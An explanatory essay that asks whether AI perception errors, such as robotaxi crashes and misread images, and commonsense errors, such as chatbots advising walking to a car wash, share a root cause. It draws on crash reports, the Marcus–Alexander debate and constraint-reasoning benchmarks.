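# Whether perception failures and commonsense failures in AI share a root cause

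## The two kinds of failure and what a shared cause would mean

AI systems make some errors that few people would make. Driverless cars and robots run into things in plain view, image-reading models miscount what a picture shows, and language models given only text recommend physically impossible actions. Researchers disagree about whether these errors come from one weakness or several. The answer affects what engineers should fix and whether one AI system can usefully check another.

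In the blog post *That Time ChatGPT Thought You Can Change a Bike Tube Without Removing the Wheel* (2026), a cyclist describes asking ChatGPT how to change an inner tube on a cargo bike. ChatGPT explained how to take the rear wheel off, then added that for a simple flat one could leave the wheel in place, pull the tyre off on one side, and patch or replace the tube. The tube can be patched this way but not replaced, because it is a closed ring around an axle that is still fixed to the frame. When the cyclist objected, ChatGPT conceded that the tube is a loop, "homeomorphic to a circle", but still argued that the axle was no obstacle. This is one user's account of one conversation, but it is not an isolated case. In a better-known exchange, which *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces to a Mastodon post, four chatbots advised a user who wanted to wash his car to walk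 to the car wash.

In the other example, on 21 May 2024, an empty driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles with the same software and map. Such errors have continued. In April 2026, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones.

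### Definitions and a hard case

A perception failure occurs when a system extracts the wrong facts from its sensors or an image. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), a paper on training image-reading models, sorts these errors into wrong objects, wrong attributes (a red apple reported as green), wrong spatial relations, wrong counts and misread text.

In a commonsense failure, the system has the facts but misses an everyday consequence of them. The advice about the tube is a good example, because the conversation contained both relevant facts (the tube is a closed loop and the wheel stays on) and there was no image to misread. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning, distinguishes misapplied knowledge, overlooked constraints and invalid inference, and a commonsense failure can take any of these forms.

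Researchers can test whether a system "has the facts". Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave twelve language models 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers added to invite calculation. Some responses noted the problem and then carried out the plan anyway. For responses of this kind from four of the models, the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90 per cent of the new answers identified the impossibility. This is good evidence that a model can have knowledge and not use it, but it comes from favourable cases, since the models had already shown some awareness of the problem. It does not show what was missing when a model never mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues also selected their items to provoke failure, so their failure rates are not everyday rates.

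A root cause is a property of a system that, if fixed, would prevent a whole class of errors. Accident investigators have long distinguished it from the immediate cause, which is the last step that went wrong. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, describes how investigators often find the part that failed, name the immediate cause and stop, so the underlying causes remain and can produce similar mishaps.

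These definitions are harder to apply on a road than to an inner tube. Suppose a driverless car brakes to a halt in moving traffic as it approaches an insurance company's billboard with a large photograph of a stop sign. Either kind of failure could cause the same braking, so engineers check the log to tell which occurred. If the entry is "stop sign, 40 metres ahead", the system recorded a false fact, which is a perception failure. If it is "billboard showing a stop sign", the system recorded the facts correctly but failed to infer that an advertisement does not regulate traffic, which is a commonsense failure.

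Even a clear log does not fully settle which kind of failure occurred. The pixels inside the printed octagon may match those of a real sign, so the recognition software has to tell the two apart using the octagon's size, its height above the road, the frame around it, and some knowledge of what billboards are for. Fixing the perception failure would then mean giving the software some common sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point in a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. He said that if he saw ripples in a stream that looked like a car, he would dismiss the impression because he knows that cars do not float. People weigh what they see against what is plausible, and on his account the systems of the time could not. A workable convention is to classify an error by the facts that the system had recorded, or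 could report, when it went wrong, and to treat why it had those facts as a further question.

### How the systems are built

Most driverless cars process a scene in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) take measurements many times a second. Object recognition software turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class such as "cyclist" or "van". Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering and braking. Several of the stages also use a detailed map that the company prepares in advance. The planner typically works from the list and the map, not the raw measurements, so it cannot steer around an object that recognition has left off the list. Some developers now train a single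 network to do much of this work at once, so there may be no list to check when looking for the source of an error.

The utility pole crash shows how a collision can depend on several stages together. According to Waymo, it required four conditions: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map separating it from the drivable surface; the perception system assigned it "a low damage score"; it lay in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

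The damage score is the hardest item on that list to classify, because the perception system produced it, but estimating how much damage a collision would do is a judgement about consequences. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that, as best he could reconstruct, the car had correctly classified the object as a utility pole but lacked common sense. Waymo's report does not confirm the classification, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". The crash is therefore a perception failure if classified by the component that produced the bad value, but on Koopman's reading it is a commonsense failure if classified by what that value meant.

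Vision-language models (VLMs) answer questions about images, and they are built differently. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, describes three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. Commonly it cuts the image into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and produces one list of numbers, a vector, for each patch; an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A connector translates these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the translated patches and the question as one sequence, and generates the answer piece by piece. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), for an image $x$ and a question $q$,

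$$V = E_\phi(x), \qquad Z = P_\theta(V), \qquad \text{input to } f_\psi = [\,Z\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\,],$$

where $E_\phi$ is the encoder, $P_\theta$ the connector, $f_\psi$ the language model and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the question in vector form.

In that study the researchers trained only the connector and kept the encoder and the language model, which had learned from text alone, fixed. Many developers train more of the system, but this setup makes it easy to see which failures each part could cause. The language model runs with or without an image, so a weakness there could show up in both settings. The encoder runs only when there is an image, so a weakness there cannot explain bad advice in answer to a text-only question about an inner tube.

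Information can also be lost in the connector between the vision encoder and the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two main connector designs. One keeps a vector for every image patch, and the other compresses the image into a small fixed number of vectors (64 in Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2). A detail lost in the compression never reaches the language model, however well that model reasons. How much the choice of design matters is unsettled. Honeybee's developers attributed large gains to a connector that preserves local detail, while MM1's developers found that the connector's design hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of visual vectors.

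A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robot movements, paired with camera images and instructions such as "put the cup in the sink". It outputs a movement, specified by how far to shift the arm, how to turn the wrist, and whether to close the gripper. Some designs round each quantity to one of a fixed set of values, which the language model generates as if they were words. Others attach a separate module that produces continuous motion. A VLA need not produce a list of objects or a written plan before the robot moves. When the gripper closes on empty air, an observer can't tell from the movement alone whether the model got the cup's location wrong or misjudged the task.

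### Three views and what they predict

The single-cause view holds that both kinds of failure come from one weakness of learned models. Its best-known defender, Marcus, argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that machine learning handles outliers, or cases unlike its training examples, badly, and that this accounts for both driverless-car crashes and absurd chatbot answers. The idea can be described in terms of a prior, which is what a model expects from similar cases before it uses the evidence of the case at hand. If nearly every red octagon in the training images was a working stop sign, the model expects another one, and the evidence of the billboard has to overcome that expectation. If this view is right, errors should follow the same pattern in both domains, becoming more common as cases depart from familiar ones. A repair that makes a model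 attend to unusual evidence in images should also help it with unusual requests in text.

On the separate-causes view, perception failures and commonsense failures have different causes and need different fixes. Giving a model a correct written description of the scene should eliminate its perception failures but not its commonsense failures. Improving its reasoning should not stop it from miscounting the objects in a photograph.

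The mixed view is that the two kinds of failure share some causes but not others, so the answer will differ from error to error. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), offers some evidence for this view. It reports that vision-language models have gaps in physical common sense similar to those of text-only models, which is what a shared cause would produce. But it traces the errors on images to several sources: reliance on text or common scenarios instead of the picture, difficulty handling several distinct objects at once, and the fact that recognizing objects is not enough to understand how they move and affect one another. Reliance on common scenarios could also cause errors in text, while trouble with several objects in one picture looks more specific to vision. The survey describes root-cause analysis of physical common sense in images and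 in the real world as incomplete, so these sources are better read as candidate causes.

The mixed view is compatible with almost any result, so it is worth testing only if it specifies in advance which errors share a cause.

Evidence from repairs can also mislead. A larger model with more training data tends to improve at many things, including things that nobody believes share a mechanism, so improvement in both domains is weak evidence for a single cause. A narrow repair in one domain that also helps in the other is much better evidence. A repair that fails to carry over counts against a single cause only if it addressed the underlying cause. Adding road edges to Waymo's map does nothing for a chatbot, but this doesn't refute Marcus, because the new map data doesn't address the underlying cause he proposes.

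### Why similar errors may have different causes

A bad tip about an inner tube and a collision with a pole are alike mainly in how they look to people. Both seem absurd because a person would easily get them right, but that reaction doesn't establish what happened inside the two systems.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar wrong answers about images can have different causes. In one example, a model gave the wrong location for a palace in a photograph. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, the model replied that it was the Forbidden City, so it had not recognized the building. In another example, a model gave the wrong native region for a moth. When asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, the model said yes, so the error came after recognition.

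The researchers turned this into a sequence of checks and ran it on four fairly small open models. A model passed the recognition check if it accepted the true name and rejected three false ones. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked again with the name in the question ("What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"). On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed recognition on 9 to 23 per cent of items. On about 37 per cent, they recognized the subject but answered wrongly even when given the name. On another 14 to 21 per cent, they recognized the subject and failed the original question but answered correctly when given the name, which suggests that they had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture.

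Each diagnosis had its own repair, such as a description of the subject, a reworded question or a supporting fact. Applying the repair that matched each item's predicted diagnosis raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. This fits the separate-causes and mixed views better than the single-cause view, but it is not decisive, because the questions concern encyclopaedic facts rather than everyday consequences, and a gain from the matching repair does not show that a different one would have failed. Vo and colleagues also warn against treating their labels as causal ground truth or assuming that every error has a single source.

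The step where an error becomes visible can also mislead investigators about its cause. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) analysed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical questions with figures and attributed 51.3 per cent of its wrong answers to misread images, though the reasoning that followed often looked consistent. An investigator who examined only the last step would have found a false conclusion and blamed the reasoning.

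Reasoning can also affect perception. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested the same model's judgement of claims about an image at successive points in its reasoning, and found that its score fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. Some apparent misreadings may therefore begin in the reasoning, as the model loses track of a picture it had initially read correctly. The two studies used different tests, so they do not show how many of the 51.3 per cent are errors of this kind.

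The same caution applies to the pole in Phoenix. The planner acted last and chose a path through the pole, but it may have worked as designed, given the pole's low damage score. Waymo made two repairs, a software update to improve the response to poles and a map update that added hard edges near them. Because the collision required all four conditions, either repair might have prevented it. Koopman reasonably called the map change a workaround, since it protects only the places that someone has remembered to map. Whether the software update fixed a root cause depends on why the score was low. Koopman guessed that someone had set the wrong value for all utility poles, probably by hand. If he is right, the root cause was an ordinary mistake in configuration and its review, and the crash is not evidence of a weakness in learned models. If a trained network produced the score, the crash would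 bear directly on the question of a shared cause. Waymo did not say in its report how the score was set.

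## The argument that one weakness explains both

Marcus set out the single-cause view in an essay published on 1 August 2024, according to Mind Matters' *Why the Artificial Intelligence Bubble May Be About To Burst* (2024). He argued that neural networks learn from examples and do well on new cases that resemble those examples, but badly on cases that are very different. Roads and conversations both keep producing such cases, because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen on a street or everything a user may ask. On this view, driverless cars and chatbots fail for the same reason, and adding data covers more cases without changing how the system treats the rest.

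Marcus traces the idea to experiments he ran in the 1990s on networks with three layers, much smaller than today's. He blames the "localism" of training, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose a developer trains a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, and every number in the training set is even, so that the last digit is always 0. After each example, training changes the weight $w_{kj}$ between hidden unit $j$ and output unit $k$ by

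$$\Delta w_{kj} = \eta\,(t_k - y_k)\,h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of the hidden unit (a positive number), $y_k$ is the network's output for that digit (between 0 and 1), $t_k$ is the correct digit and $\eta$ is a small step size. For the last digit $t_k$ is 0 every time, so every change pushes the weight down, and the unit learns to output 0 whatever comes in. The other output units have meanwhile learned to copy, but their weights are separate and the last unit gains nothing from them. When the developer enters 1111, the network will tend to answer 1110. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have guessed the rule "copy every digit".

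Marcus's favourite illustration is the English past tense, which he studied with the psychologist Steven Pinker. They argued that the mind handles irregular verbs (sing, sang; think, thought) by similarity to other verbs, and regular verbs by a rule. The rule lets speakers add -ed to a verb they have never heard, however odd it sounds, as in Pinker's example "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus thinks a self-driving car needs a similarly abstract rule, "don't run into big things", so that it avoids a trailer even if it has never encountered one lying at that angle. He thinks neural networks have no good way of acquiring such a rule.

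### The overturned trailer

The trailer example comes from a Wall Street Journal video, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube. At about 2.30 am on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson was driving through Fontana, California, in a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. The car hit an overturned lorry and Hendrickson died. Koopman, in a comment Marcus quotes in full, said that nobody had trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so "it just didn't know what it was". He said a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

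The video also contains other explanations. Autopilot relied mainly on cameras, while some competing systems also had lidar, which can detect an obstacle without recognizing what it is. A former Tesla employee who had labelled training images said the cameras were badly calibrated, so a truck could appear on the road in one view and several feet off it in another. In a similar crash near Los Angeles, one camera detected a wrecked pickup truck and another did not. Tesla said the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before the impact. If it was braking for the trailer, the software had detected an obstacle of some kind, but too late to avoid the crash.

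Lidar or better calibration might have saved Hendrickson, but neither would make a network better at unusual cases in general. The crash is compatible with Marcus's explanation, but it doesn't support that explanation over a sensor fault. When a Waymo car hit a utility pole, Koopman himself suspected a quite different cause, namely that someone had typed in a wrong value.

Another problem with the proposed rule, "don't run into big things," is that it depends on the perception that failed in Fontana. A car can follow the rule only if it detects a big thing ahead. Developers could make the car brake on weaker evidence, but it would then also brake for shadows.

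### Cummings's comparison with language models

Such braking for no visible reason is common enough to have a name, phantom braking. By May 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The figure comes from *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser to the regulator.

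Cummings argues that the AI in vehicles rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both, she writes, use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and both give heavy weight to recent words or actions. Neither can judge whether its estimate is good enough to act on. Her best example is a June 2022 crash involving a robotaxi from the company Cruise. Halfway through a left turn, the robotaxi predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, though the other car was going too fast to turn. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both cars.

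If the robotaxi estimated the other car's speed correctly, its mistake was a failure of common sense, much like ChatGPT's advice about the inner tube. It would then be better evidence for a shared weakness than the trailer case, where the dispute is over what the car detected.

"The same principles" is harder to defend as a description of the cars of 2023. Most driverless cars used the staged design, whose recognition stage learned from examples that people had labelled. The former Tesla employee in the Journal's video did this work, marking cars, pedestrians, lane lines and red lights. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. The cars also had maps, range measurements and hand-written code, which play no part in how a language model produces an answer. The two technologies shared statistical learning in a broad sense, which is too general a similarity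 to help an engineer decide what to repair.

The comparison fits some newer systems much better. Some developers train a single network on recorded driving to turn camera images into a path, and that network predicts the next movement roughly as a language model predicts the next word. Vision-language-action models are even closer, since their developers start from a language model. Cummings's claim was too broad when she made it, but it now describes part of the field fairly well.

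Some of her other cases have nothing to do with statistical guessing. A Waymo car blocked a San Francisco street because someone had not fully shut its back door, and about 20 Cruise cars caused a traffic jam after losing their connection to the company's remote operators. Her article also treats coding errors as a separate problem from poor judgement under uncertainty, so even her version of the argument does not explain many failures.

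### Reasons to expect separate causes

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it partly to the amount of processing that sight requires. In his 1985 essay *Robots That Rove*, he estimated that vision alone needs a billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the cleverest insects have. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power might bring them to the level of reptiles.

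In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) later used an analogy to illustrate the other half of the paradox, why calculation is easy for machines. He compared procedural thought to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. In his analogy, people can calculate only by concentrating hard enough to still the water, and they do it imperfectly, but an engineer can make the ripples in a shallow pan.

Moravec's paradox separates formal reasoning from perception, so a machine can reason without being able to see. But the paradox gives little reason to think that failures of perception and of everyday physical sense have different causes, because in Moravec's image that sense belongs with sight and movement. Knowing that water runs out through a slotted spoon takes no calculation, and children learn such things largely by handling objects.

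A shortage of data is a more promising candidate. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has a comparable stock of recorded robot movements. If the gap explains why robots fumble, the solution is to collect more recordings, which would not improve a chatbot's advice about bicycles.

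Marcus could accept all of this. A robot trained on fewer examples meets more situations unlike any of them, so its troubles would be a severe case of the weakness Marcus describes. The two accounts differ over what should happen once the recordings exist. On Goldberg's account, the gap would close, and robots should then make everyday errors about as rarely as language models do on everyday text. Marcus would expect robots to keep failing in situations the recordings don't cover.

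### Measuring "unusual" before the failure

That last prediction is useful only if "situations that the recordings don't cover" is defined independently of the failures. If a case counts as unusual because the system got it wrong, the explanation fits every possible error. Marcus has not always avoided this problem. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), he called a driverless car getting stuck in concrete "a novel edge case", but nobody had rated wet concrete for novelty beforehand. The same post also counts ten stalled cars, although they stalled because they lost their connection to their control centre.

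A fair test would settle the measure first. Let $d(x)$ stand for the distance between a case $x$ and the training examples, worked out before anyone has seen the system's answer. The single-cause view predicts that

$$P(\text{error} \mid d(x) = d)$$

rises with $d$ for cars and for chatbots alike. The two curves need not coincide, since there is no common scale for trailers and sentences. But if either kind of system made many errors at small $d$, those errors would need some other explanation.

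Choosing $d$ is difficult even for the toy network. Counting changed digits is a poor measure, because 1111 and 1110 differ in a single digit, yet the network handles one and fails on the other. Marcus's theory provides a better measure, which is whether any digit stayed constant throughout training. This can be checked in advance and correctly predicts the error. His essay gives no comparable test for a large model, and developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders examine the training data.

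Marcus has found support in more recent work on text. In August 2025 he responded to an Arizona State University study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The abstract describes such reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Marcus commented that this was the weakness he had identified in 1998 (reproduced on the blog Floor Sweepings, 2025). This is the kind of evidence his theory needs for language, but the study does not cover cars, so the link between the two domains still rests on analogy.

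Without a measure of how unusual a situation is for the network, the strongest evidence against Marcus comes from errors in situations that hardly anyone would call unusual. NHTSA describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Tesla at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. Trucks turn across rural highways every day. NHTSA also analysed 109 crashes in detail from its Autopilot investigation, and in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. An attentive driver would often have had time to react, but the figures don't measure how well the training data covered each scene. Someone defending Marcus could argue that the light or the angle at Warrenton was rare in the network's training data, which may be true but would have to be measured.

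### Whether larger models remove the errors

In June 2022, two years before the outlier essay, the blogger Scott Alexander raised the same question when he challenged Marcus's earlier articles on language models. Marcus had published lists of absurd completions by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 as signs that this approach to AI lacked something basic. In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The newer version handled between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

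When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24, and the newer model gave four. The original GPT-3's solution for a dining table too wide for a doorway was to cut the door in half with a table saw, while its successor's was to take the legs off the table. The successor's answer for a lawyer with stained trousers was still to wear a bathing suit to court, although it now included a note that this was not normally appropriate. Alexander concluded that each error Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two in a bigger model of much the same design, and so was little evidence of what such models could never do.

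In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that fixing particular examples had not fixed the general problem, the lack of any model of how the world works. He offered to bet that he and his co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that it got right and the newer model got wrong. When Davis checked the full set, he found a smaller improvement and some new errors.

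Davis's objection can be taken further, because these models answer partly at random. A model that gets each prompt right with probability $p$ will fail some on the first attempt, and when it retries those, it will get a share $p$ of them right on average without having improved. Four and a half out of six is a high share to explain this way, but six prompts are too few to tell how much of it was luck.

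Alexander declined the bet because he agreed that Marcus would win it. In his second post on Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that the ability to model the world is just deeper pattern-matching, which people acquire gradually and use unevenly. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent to GPT-3's 63. One child is a small sample, but his point was that nobody would say she lacked some essential component.

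If Alexander is right, a misread photograph and absurd advice could both come from too little of the same learning, and a larger model should reduce both. He and Marcus disagree about how to fix these failures. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI needs a new approach at 90 per cent, against the 60 per cent he took from Alexander's forecasts. He put the chance that AI needs symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules such as "add -ed", at 80 per cent, while Alexander's figure was 34 per cent.

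In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, written around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus concede that newer models no longer make the specific mistakes that GPT-3 made. But they give new examples from an OpenAI model, which answered that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth and confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. They argue that such mistakes keep appearing because nobody has found a robust solution. The car wash question of 2026 is a more recent example.

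Alexander's prediction about particular errors has held up well. So has Marcus's prediction that there would be others, but his was easier to fulfill, since two experts trying to break a system will usually succeed. Neither man used a fixed set of questions, so their exchange can't show how quickly such errors are becoming rarer, or whether errors about images are declining too.

### How the 2026 survey sorts the failures

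The survey by Song and colleagues tries more systematically to say which failures belong together, sorting them by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. Reasoning is either embodied (about the physical world and action in it) or non-embodied. Non-embodied reasoning is either informal, such as intuitive and social judgement, or formal, such as logic and arithmetic. The survey also distinguishes three kinds of failure. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in one domain. Robustness issues are answers that change when someone rewords a question without altering its meaning.

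The distinction between embodied and non-embodied reasoning is different from the one between perception and common sense, though the two are easily confused. The survey's definition of embodied reasoning includes physical questions asked in plain text, so the advice about the inner tube would count as embodied.

The survey's lists of causes partly support each view. Counting errors are evidence for separate causes. In text, the survey traces them mainly to how models split words into pieces and keep track of position, and to the make-up of the training data. In pictures, it gives the difficulty with several objects at once as a possible cause. Although the mistake looks the same in both, a better way of splitting words would not improve counting in pictures. Robot plans also fail for a separate reason, which is that a model generates them step by step without any mechanism for detecting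 that an earlier step has gone wrong.

According to the survey, other failures, such as confirmation bias and the tendency of old information to crowd out newer updates, appear in informal, formal and embodied reasoning. Models also tend to stick to learned patterns after the context has changed, which is close to what Marcus describes. The survey reports two proposed causes for this: attention that spreads too thinly over complex tasks, and training on next-word prediction, which rewards likely continuations over considered ones. The second could affect chatbots, vision-language models and the robots built on them. It can't explain the errors of a driving system whose recognition software was trained on labelled images instead of next-word prediction.

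The survey is inconsistent about robots that misjudge what they can do with an object. It describes these errors as "fundamental shortcomings" in one place and lists them among the application-specific limitations in another. A fundamental failure would probably share a cause with errors in text, while an application-specific one would need its own fix, such as the physics simulators the survey recommends.

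## The car wash question, a physical error made in text alone

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted an exchange in which he asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

Within days Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one gateway, tested 53 of them on the question. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports 42 answers of "walk" and 11 of "drive". When Opper repeated the question ten more times with each model, the answer was "drive" every time for five models, sometimes for 15 and never for 33.

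Most of the wrong answers argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking. Some of the right answers were also poorly reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar first answered that one should drive, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten repeat runs it made the same argument but concluded every time that one should walk.

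Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, of whom 71.5 per cent said drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. Commenters on Hacker News (2026) objected that nobody had screened out careless answers or asked for reasons. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole result. If careless people pressed a button at random and everyone else was right, 57 per cent of the sample must have been careless.

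Like the inner tube question, the car wash question involves no image, so perception can't explain the error. This doesn't show that errors about images have the same source. But with text, researchers can change one fact at a time, see how the answer changes, and then look for the same pattern in pictures.

### Distance and purpose

The developers of HOB and CORE-100, two sets of questions with unstated requirements, did this with seven open models whose word probabilities they could read directly. They stopped each prompt where the answer belongs and compared the probabilities of the two possible words:

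$$s(x) = \log p(\text{WALK} \mid x) - \log p(\text{DRIVE} \mid x)$$

A positive score favours walking. The developers computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, first for the car wash and then for a trip to buy coffee, where the right choice does depend on distance.

In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97) but lay lower. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the output, since otherwise the two curves would have coincided. But if the models had accounted for the need to bring the car, the car wash curve would have been flat and below zero, because walking makes no sense at any distance.

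Take Qwen3.5-27B at 10 metres. Its score was 6.1 for coffee and 2.4 for the car wash, which correspond to odds of about 450 to 1 and 11 to 1 in favour of walking. The purpose of the trip had cut the odds by a factor of 40, and the model still preferred to walk. It switched to driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 3 kilometres for coffee. As a rough approximation,

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - c,$$

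where $d$ is the distance and $c$ is the weight that the model gives to the purpose. For a person the purpose settles the matter. In these models it was one consideration to be added to the others, and a short distance could outweigh it.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving at 100 metres, the distance in the test question. Its average shift was 2.5, hardly more than Qwen3.5-27B's 2.4, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with (a score of 0.9 for coffee at 10 metres). So it got the right answer without giving the purpose noticeably more weight than Qwen3.5-27B did.

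The scores are fairly direct evidence of a prior at work. The models favor walking for short trips, and the details of the particular case shift that preference too little. However, the scores capture only the models' first inclination, since the models wrote out no reasoning before the scored word. The scores also don't show what computation produced them.

The same models did better with some other requirements. When the developers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, five of six models rejected the shop at every price. When they varied how far someone had to take a large purchase to get it home, four of six accounted for its weight at every distance. The models failed most often on the presence constraint, which requires some object to be at the destination.

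HOB, a set of 500 prompts, shows the same weakness on a larger scale. Fourteen models averaged 61.5 per cent on its presence questions, against 82 to 93 per cent on the four other kinds. In a set of 19 scenarios, the developers also varied the strength of the misleading cue, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to two miles. Average accuracy rose from 70 per cent with the strongest cue to 84 per cent with the weakest. The earlier difficulty with Marcus's theory was that nobody had measured how unusual a case was before the system failed. Here the developers set cue strength in advance and it predicted the errors, although it isn't a measure of unusualness.

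### Scoring both halves of a pair

A high score on such questions can be misleading. If the right answer is always to respect the constraint, a model that answers "drive" every time gets full marks. Researchers therefore need paired questions that differ in one decisive fact, so they can check whether the answer changes with it.

HOB has versions with the constraint removed, but they change too much else. In one, the car wash question becomes one about collecting a gift card from the counter. The developers built CORE-100 to fix this, with 100 pairs whose two versions differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters preferred the action the constraint requires (such as driving) when the constraint was present, and at least four of five preferred the alternative when it was removed.

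Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ the share that choose the same action when it has been removed. The two measures are then selectivity and balanced accuracy:

$$S = p_A - p_R, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + S}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two halves. A model that always chooses the constrained action has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is what random guessing would get on average.

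Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint was active and 18.4 per cent of the time when it was absent. Its selectivity is $1.000 - 0.184 = 0.816$ and its balanced accuracy is $1.816/2 = 0.908$. The human raters' selectivity is $0.965 - 0.098 = 0.867$ and their balanced accuracy is 0.934.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
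| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

The comparison favors people, because the developers used the same ratings to select the pairs. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of ten models when only the active half is counted, but fourth when both halves are counted.

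Presence constraints were again the hardest. On the 16 presence pairs, the ten models chose the constrained action 73 per cent of the time when it was correct, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 did so 47 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose driving 46 per cent of the time on average.

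Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the active presence questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 per cent of the time. The developers' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is therefore fair for GPT-5.4 but too sweeping for the whole group.

### Applying constraints that are absent

The removed half of CORE-100 measures the opposite error, choosing the constrained action when nothing requires it, which the developers call over-activation. This error was more common. Ten models were tested on 100 pairs each, for a total of 1,000 cases. In 720 cases, the model's usual answer was right for both versions. In 216, the model chose the constrained action both times, and in 62 it missed the constraint when it applied.

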